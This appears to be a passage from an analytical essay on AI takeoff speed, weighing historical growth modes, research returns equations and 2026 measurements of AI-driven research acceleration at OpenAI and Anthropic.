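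Byrnes infers that the human brain learns by a fairly simple and powerful method that nobody has yet discovered, and that language models lack it. He guesses that once an AI with this method began to look promising, 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it far beyond human ability. That would take two years at most, even if AI did nothing to improve itself. Such an AI could have more neurons than a person and think faster, and its copies could merge what they had learned.

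The human example shows that a single brain design can be enough to produce rockets, but it doesn't show that one mind could do so alone. Humans took about 300,000 years to build rockets, and by the usual estimate more than 100 billion people have lived. Byrnes also mentions Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created without having learned any other language. This is impressive evidence of what brains can do without inherited knowledge. But the children created it as a group, after new schools brought them together from the late 1970s, and younger children who joined later made the grammar more systematic.

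An AI with such a brain would not have to wait 300,000 years, because it could read what people have already discovered. But its competitors could read the same material, so it would not get the advantage over them that humans got over chimpanzees by being the only species with accumulated knowledge.

Readers of *Foom and Doom 1* questioned whether there is a simple method left to discover. One noted that several quite different language model designs perform about as well as the standard one, which suggests that most improvement comes from scale. Another replied that all these designs might share the same limitation. Byrnes also predicted that language models would never reach superintelligence. That forecast looks less secure now that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, though his own test was whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in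 revenue without human help.

### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson looks for the same turning points in the growth of population and output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubled at a roughly steady rate, described the estimates well. The table combines figures from his *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022) with dates from his *The Growth Groove Game*. For animals, it shows how long the largest brains took to double in size.

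| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Increase in speed | Hanson's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 500 million years ago | 30 million years | – | Reproduction spreads useful genes |
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years | About 120 times | People copy one another's behaviour |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years | About 240 times | Travel, trade and conquest connect distant regions |
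| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years | About 60 times | Networks of experts share techniques |

Hanson thinks innovation is usually smooth because it consists of many small improvements, so he is sceptical of forecasts that depend on a leap in one technology. But the few changes that raised the rate of innovation itself were enormous, and each took much less time than output had previously taken to double.

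Hanson therefore expects another such change within about ten more doublings, or 150 years. If it speeds up growth by 60 to 240 times, as the earlier ones did, output will double every three weeks to three months. Even at the slower rate, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. Three transitions are limited evidence for this forecast, and Hanson wrote in 2000 that the pattern only "weakly" suggested a new growth mode.

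Hanson's forecast could count as either a slow or a fast takeoff on Christiano's test, depending on how quickly growth accelerates. If the growth rate rose sixtyfold over ten years, by the same percentage each year, world output would complete a four-year doubling about a year before the first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would be slow. If the same rise took three years, no four-year doubling would finish before the first one-year doubling began, so the takeoff would be fast.

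### Spreading ideas or creating them?

Hanson argues that every new growth mode came from better ways of spreading innovations, not better ways of creating them. If so, cleverer minds may not be enough to start the next one. His book *The Age of Em* predicted very fast growth in an economy run by computer copies of human brains, but he now has doubts about that prediction because the growth did not come mainly from spreading innovations faster.

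Hanson acknowledges a problem with his explanation. Language, writing and electronic communication all made ideas much easier to spread, but growth rates did not jump when they appeared. He suggests that they were necessary but not sufficient. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since almost any invention could be a necessary step towards a later jump.

Hanson's explanations have also varied. In *The Growth Groove Game*, he suspects that farming sped up growth because domesticated plants and animals carried innovations inside them. Anyone who had a better seed had the innovation, and that seed might let people settle a whole new territory, whereas a better shoe helps only a little. He presents both explanations as guesses.

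A commenter on *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* objects that creating and spreading are the same process. Natural selection works on variations that arise when organisms reproduce, and people often change an idea while copying it. The collective brain theory implies the same, because people who hear more ideas have more to combine.

The distinction can still help show what holds a society back. If a population keeps reinventing the same snare and losing it, putting its inventors in touch with one another would help more than doubling their number. Once a population has spread every idea it has, only new ideas would help. AI research may be closer to the second case, since researchers around the world can read a new paper the day it appears, although companies keep many of their best methods secret.

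### How good are the growth data?

For most of the two million years, the output figures are guesses about how many people were alive. In an earlier version of the 2000 paper, Hanson explains that he took the series from the economist Brad DeLong, who joined estimates of output to older estimates of population, and changed it to fit newer estimates of prehistoric population.

A doubling time of 250,000 years implies that the population grew about 256-fold between two million years ago and the start of farming, but not that it grew steadily. The total growth would be the same if the population had stayed flat until 100,000 years ago and then doubled about every 11,000 years until farming began. Genetic studies give conflicting results, so they can't show whether growth was steady.

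Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* (2021) accepts that growth has been far faster since the Industrial Revolution than before, but notes that this could reflect either a new mode of growth or continuous acceleration. Suppose more people have more ideas, which let the land support more people, so the growth rate rises in proportion to the population. Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If the population doubled eight times in the two million years before farming, the first doubling would have taken about a million years and the eighth about 8,000. The next would have taken about 4,000 years, even if nobody had found a better way to spread ideas.

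Hanson's steps and a smooth curve therefore both fit the early data, but they imply different things for AI. In a model with steps, growth settles at a new, faster rate, while in the simplest model of continuous acceleration it keeps speeding up until something runs out. Neither model fits recent decades perfectly, because growth hasn't accelerated. World output now takes about 23 years to double, which is slower than Hanson's industrial rate.

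### What would better spreading mean among AIs?

AIs can already pass on what they know by exact copying, which people can't do. An AI's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the weights file can duplicate it. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, small populations lose skills because learners usually fall short of the person they copy. Exact copying avoids that loss, so no group of AIs would be too small to keep what it knows.

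But exact copies of an AI model don't vary, and improvement requires variation. That variation has to come from giving the copies different tasks or further training, and combining what they have learned is then harder than copying it. Developers routinely average updates from thousands of chips training one model in sync, but if copies train separately for a long time, merging their weights can damage abilities that each of them had.

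Written notes avoid this problem, because any model can read them. They are slower than copying weights, and a mistake can spread to every reader. They also leave out whatever the writer can't put into words, as a bread recipe does.

Running many agents in parallel helps most when a problem has independent parts. Yudkowsky points out that some discoveries have to come in order, since nobody could invent the transistor before someone had discovered electricity. A million agents could try a million approaches to the next step at once, but they would have to finish that step before starting any that depend on it.

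Any group that accumulates knowledge also needs a way to tell good ideas from bad ones. In the comment on Mowshowitz's *Response*, Pope describes how a model could improve by itself. It produces many answers, a judge picks the best, and developers train the next model on those. They can repeat this as long as the judge can recognise a better answer. The method works very well in chess, where the rules determine who won, and in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It works less well for scientific theories or military strategies, because sooner or later the answers the judge picks are no longer the best ones.

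In a 2023 comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Byrnes compared language models with mathematicians. Mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics. Language models at the time could not keep improving in that way. Mathematics is one of the easiest subjects in which to give them that ability, because proof checkers can verify their results. Success there is therefore weak evidence that AIs could do the same in subjects without a reliable way to check results.

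### Do groups of AI agents accumulate knowledge?

*A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research on groups of learning agents and concluded that the agents still failed at "compounding innovation", in which each new idea creates opportunities for others. Agents in a small, unchanging world soon settle into a routine and stop producing anything new to learn from. Competition keeps them learning for longer, but in two-player contests they tend to end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Agents that imitate an expert learn only what the expert already does.

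Small-scale experiments have produced some cultural accumulation in AI agents. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained agents in successive generations. New agents could learn from earlier ones but also had to explore for themselves. These agents did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. The result depended on a balance between copying and exploring, as expected from the social learning models.

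Too much sharing can make a group less innovative. In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Eleni Nisioti and colleagues had language models play Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine items such as earth and water to make new ones. Groups whose members' contacts changed over time did better than groups in which everyone was always connected to everyone else. Muthukrishna and Henrich make the same point about people.

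A single saved idea can make a large difference. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (2025), Mirac Suzgun and colleagues let models keep notes from one problem to the next without changing their weights. GPT-4o at first solved only about 10 per cent of puzzles in the Game of 24, in which players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. It then found a short program that solved the puzzles, saved it in its notes and reused it. Its success rate rose to 99 per cent, which left almost no room for further improvement.

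In *AgentRxiv* (2025), Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor set up something closer to a scientific community. They gave teams of AI agents an archive of their own research reports and asked them to find ways to improve a language model's reasoning. The model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 70.2 to 78.2 per cent when a team could build on its earlier reports. When several teams shared the archive, progress was faster and the score reached 79.8 per cent, so access to other teams' work added much less than the first 8 points, at least on this task.

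These experiments used models much weaker than today's and tasks that are easy to score, so they are a poor guide to how much knowledge current AIs could accumulate in open-ended research. But they suggest that a means of passing on knowledge is not enough by itself. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had groups of agents play a game in which giving to others made the whole group richer. After each round, the most successful agents survived, and newcomers could learn from their strategies. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative over the generations and earned far more than groups of GPT-4o agents, although both had the same opportunity to learn from their predecessors.

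## Do AI systems invent, and does that speed up AI research?

The psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023) that language models could pass on what people already knew but couldn't add to it. They compared the models to writing, print and libraries, which help people learn from one another but don't produce discoveries. They pointed out that children, besides learning from others, explore the world and find things out for themselves.

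In one of their tests, people and AI models had to choose an object for a task, such as drawing a circle without a compass, given a ruler, a teapot and a stove. The teapot works because it has a round base to draw around, while the ruler usually goes with a compass but doesn't help here. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object about 85 per cent of the time and adults about 96 per cent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, chose it about 76 per cent of the time, and an OpenAI model released only months earlier about 9 per cent. The children's lead over GPT-4 was much smaller than GPT-4's lead over the older model.

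### Two discoveries

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with neighbours one unit apart, each point away from the edge has four others at that distance. If the grid shrinks until five steps make one unit, each such point has twelve, because a point three steps across and four steps up is also one unit away (3² + 4² = 5²). If 65 steps make one unit, it has 36.

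Larger grids can therefore give each point more partners, but the number rises very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the average number of partners would always grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of points. The model proved that some arrangements do better. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

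The other discovery concerns operators, which are rules for transforming a space, for example by stretching or turning it. When a globe spins, most lines through its centre move, but the axis stays where it is. Mathematicians call the axis an invariant subspace. They had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional kind of space used in quantum mechanics, maps some smaller closed subspace into itself. By the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators without such a subspace on other infinite-dimensional spaces, but nobody had done so on a Hilbert space.

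On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

The models can't have copied either answer, because neither was known before. Systems that began by imitating text can therefore invent, at least in mathematics. But people chose both problems, and mathematicians can reliably check whether a proof is correct.

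### From imitation to graded problems

While a language model is learning to predict text, it scores best by matching what people wrote, including their mistakes. It gets no credit for a correct proof that differs from the one in the textbook.

When developers later train a model on problems that a program can grade, the model makes many attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. A method that no person has ever used gets the same reward as a familiar one if it works.

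Graded training reinforces successful attempts, so a model must sometimes succeed before this training can improve it. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, training can reinforce that attempt until it succeeds once in 100, and later once in ten. Imitation provides the early successes, because a model trained to imitate thousands of proofs is far more likely to write a correct one than a model that starts by producing random symbols.

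A grader is also useful after training. A model that finds a proof once in 1,000 attempts has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one proof in 5,000 attempts, and a proof checker can identify it. The same success rate would be much less useful for designing a new kind of school, because there would be no quick way to tell which of the 5,000 proposals would work.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training contributes more to a model's abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that learning to predict text creates those abilities and that later methods mostly draw them out. He tracks log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain as if it were choosing among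 2.7 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words).

OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and Pachocki writes that groundbreaking results began after it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76. If better prediction caused those results, the ability to invent was a by-product of learning to imitate, much as Deutsch thinks it was in humans.

However, OpenAI also trains its models on graded problems, so one upgrade can't show which stage mattered more. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, found that three of four measures of ability began to rise faster around the time developers introduced reasoning models and used more graded training. The fourth measure uses unusual machine-learning tasks and gives models only five chances to submit working code. Progress on it did not speed up, possibly because recent graded training had not concentrated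 on such tasks. One way to separate the effects of the two stages would be to give the same graded training to several models that differed only in how well they predicted text.

### Who has the ideas in AI research?

To speed up its own development, AI has to contribute to AI research, and a proof about points in a plane doesn't make the next model better. So far, people seem to have had most of the important ideas in AI research.

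OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) summarises their answers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, researchers working on pretraining (the prediction stage) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had thought of the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

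Such recollections are weak evidence, because people may remember their own contributions best. A more controlled comparison uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, in 82 steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, asked six models to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made training about 1 per cent faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. The apparent gains of two older models were random noise.

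METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 per cent improvement, mostly on ideas that fail. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the AI ideas were usable in principle, but that many were not very original. METR published these results in July 2026, so the newest models might well do better.

Several researchers have complained that AI picks only the low-hanging fruit. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, extend the metaphor by comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach two metres easily clears the lower branches, but people then have to pick the rest at their old speed. The harvest keeps speeding up only if the robots get taller, and an intelligence explosion would require the picked apples to make taller robots possible.

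### The condition for an explosion

Economists who study innovation use an equation that makes this condition precise. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how much work AI can do on a given set of chips, and let *R* be the amount of research effort. Then

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *aR*^λ*A*^(−β)

The left side is the growth rate of the software. On the right, *a* is the basic productivity of research. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes software improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by about 1.4.

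Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling *A* lets those chips do twice as much research, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β), and growth therefore accelerates only if λ exceeds β. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each doubling, relative to the last | 0.93 | 1.07 |
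| Time for 3 doublings | 2.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Time for 10 doublings | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |
| Time for 20 doublings | 11.2 years | 41.8 years |
| Time for unlimited doublings | 14.9 years | Never finishes |

Software can't improve without limit, so progress in the first case must eventually slow. Until then the two cases are hard to tell apart, because after three doublings they differ by only about five months, and measures of software progress are probably too rough to detect that.

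The productivity *a* affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates. If *a* were twice as large, every time in the table would be half as long, but each doubling would still take 0.93 or 1.07 times as long as the last. Progress can therefore be very fast without being self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a similar model, and adds that AI development could become self-amplifying before anyone notices it speeding up.

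Progress could also be fast if λ were less than β but the number of chips kept growing. More chips can do more research, which improves the software, so each chip can then do more research. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, each doubling of the number of chips would eventually produce five doublings of software efficiency.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that fully automating AI research would not guarantee an explosion either, because ideas may get harder to find or some input other than thinking may be scarce.

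### What prehistory can tell us about the equation

Human prehistory is most informative about *R*. Anyone who measured research effort by counting modern-sized brains would have predicted far more innovation before farming than archaeologists have found. People added to *R* only if they worked on improving things, and their work lasted only if others could learn and retain it.

The equation also has no term for forgetting, which it would need to describe small, isolated populations. The omission matters less for AI developers, because they can store exact copies of software.

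Prehistory is much weaker evidence about how quickly *R* rises with *A*. If natural selection rarely favored invention, the growth of the hominin brain doesn't show how much more research a better mind does. Stone tools also can't show whether λ is greater than β for software. Technological progress sped up over the long run, but populations grew too, so more effort may have made up for increasing difficulty. Only evidence from AI research can settle the values of λ and β, and how much research a better AI adds.

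### Estimating the returns

If software has improved at a steady rate, growth in research effort must have just offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of the effort. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2's ability to predict text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. If research effort doubled every twelve months over the same period, λ/β is 1.33 and the condition for acceleration holds, but if effort doubled every six months, λ/β is 0.67 and the condition fails.

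The result depends on what counts as effort. AI companies' computing power has generally grown much faster than their research staff, so an estimate that counts only staff gives a higher ratio than one that also counts computing power for experiments.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a forecast for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that the ratio probably lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle estimate of 1.2, the same as in the first case in the table. They concluded that fully automated AI research would have about a 60 per cent chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 per cent chance of fitting in more than ten. In their model the returns fall as software approaches its limits, so the acceleration doesn't last. Their range for the ratio is a reasonable summary of what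 is known, but because it runs from well below 1 to well above it, the forecast depends heavily on judgement.

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They estimate that progress would sustain itself if a one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has made it about 9 per cent more productive.

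Epoch AI estimates that the leading models gain about 14 points a year, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At that rate, a productivity gain of 9 per cent per point compounds to slightly more than a threefold increase over a year, and a gain of 15 per cent per point to a sevenfold one. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening. In a note about their paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and say that its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on the discovery of better algorithms.

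### Do experiments set the pace?

Davidson and Houlden's forecast assumes that many artificial researchers can make rapid progress without more chips. The main objection is that AI research depends on experiments. If researchers spend half their time waiting for training runs to finish, even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed of their research.

Pachocki thinks AI might produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. But he acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. He is optimistic because researchers have often missed simple ideas for years, and a model that reasoned well might find many of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science far more than fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

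Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. In their baseline analysis, more research labour could make up for a shortage of computing power, but it could not when they accounted for the growing size of the leading models.

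These opposite results come from different assumptions about how large a model a useful experiment requires. The chips that trained a leading model in 2019 could now run many tests on models of that size, but hardly any on a model like GPT-6. If tests on small models reliably show what will work in large ones, a fixed number of chips can support more and more research as software improves. If they don't, each new generation of models needs more chips to run the same number of useful experiments.

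Historical data can't easily settle this, because staff and computing power grew together. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill therefore call for direct tests. For example, a company could cut some teams' computing power for a few months and see how much their progress slowed.

OpenAI regards computing power as a possible constraint that could matter more as others ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues describe one way AI might ease this constraint, by earning enough money to buy more chips. That would take longer than changing software, because people would have to build the chips and the power stations.

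### How much faster has AI research become?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the most detailed figures. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. In one breakdown, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code that serves models to users.

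Part of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them, which would have made the rise smaller. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's figures are well below what popular forecasts imply. He finds that the length of tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts predicted.

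OpenAI also asked researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep its best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent. If six people with the agents do as much as ten without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. When asked separately about their team's computing power, researchers gave a median answer of 30 per cent, which suggests that they find computing power harder to give up than staff.

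Self-reports from Anthropic are much higher. METR investigated the company for 11 weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that employees rated themselves about 12 times as productive with its best internal model. METR found a much smaller effect on the models, whose benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

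Some of the difference is easy to explain. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers were contributing eight times as much code a day, but the company warns that this figure almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. An engineer who writes code eight times as fast must still decide what to write and wait for experiments to run.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. On those figures, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without AI's help. The benchmarks may exaggerate the improvement because their tasks are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

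Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions partly by arguing that the details would help other companies go faster.

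The speed-up was larger than some experts had expected. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. OpenAI's progress looks closer to that forecast. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the capabilities index, only 17 per cent more than Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the two companies' figures use different versions of the index and different starting dates.

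OpenAI's pretraining record shows a much sharper change. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that loss (log-perplexity) has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025. Researchers normally expect loss to fall more slowly as models improve, because each further reduction takes a larger increase in computing power.

This doesn't mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite being almost three years apart, because OpenAI was then improving its models mainly through training after pretraining. Almost any real progress in pretraining would look fast by comparison. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured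 it, but doubts this himself. In a footnote, Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation. He does say that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Measures like these also lag behind the research. METR (2026) notes that an improvement in capabilities becomes visible only once a finished model has it. If AI began making important discoveries in October, the scores of models trained in September would not reflect them.

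None of these figures establishes that λ is greater than β. A company that adopts useful tools may double its speed once and then stay there, which over a single year would look the same as the start of an explosion. A better test would be whether each improvement in AI produced a larger increase in speed than the last, without faster growth in staff or chips.

### Can AI choose what to work on?

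Choosing experiments well would reduce the need for computing power. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks. A person or a model designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent runs them for everyone, so programming skill makes little difference. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt at each task among 24 human experts. If this carried over to a whole company, 1,000 chips with the model choosing experiments would produce as much progress as 2,300 chips with the experts choosing. The models' efficiency on these tasks had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

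Models do much worse at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would do as well as that model about once in 25 attempts. In a November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and a third below it.

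The two results are compatible because the tests measure different skills. In TasteVal, a researcher can run an experiment and use the result to adjust the next one, and the outcome shows how good the choices were. In TASTE, models have to judge proposals before anyone has tried them, and their judgments are graded against expert opinion. The experts could be wrong about some pairs, which we would learn only from whether the proposals later succeed. Still, we would expect this contrast from training on problems with clear grades, which gives a model little practice at judging ideas whose value may not be clear for years.

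OpenAI's researchers also think they are still better than AI at deciding which directions are promising, and in the September data agents seldom did high-level planning. This could limit the speed-up even if everything else were automated. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the remaining tenth at their old speed, research would go only ten times as fast. But that limit would last only as long as people were needed for the remaining tenth. One pretraining researcher told OpenAI that people were still better at judging which ideas deserved attention, but had no confidence that this would stay true for long.
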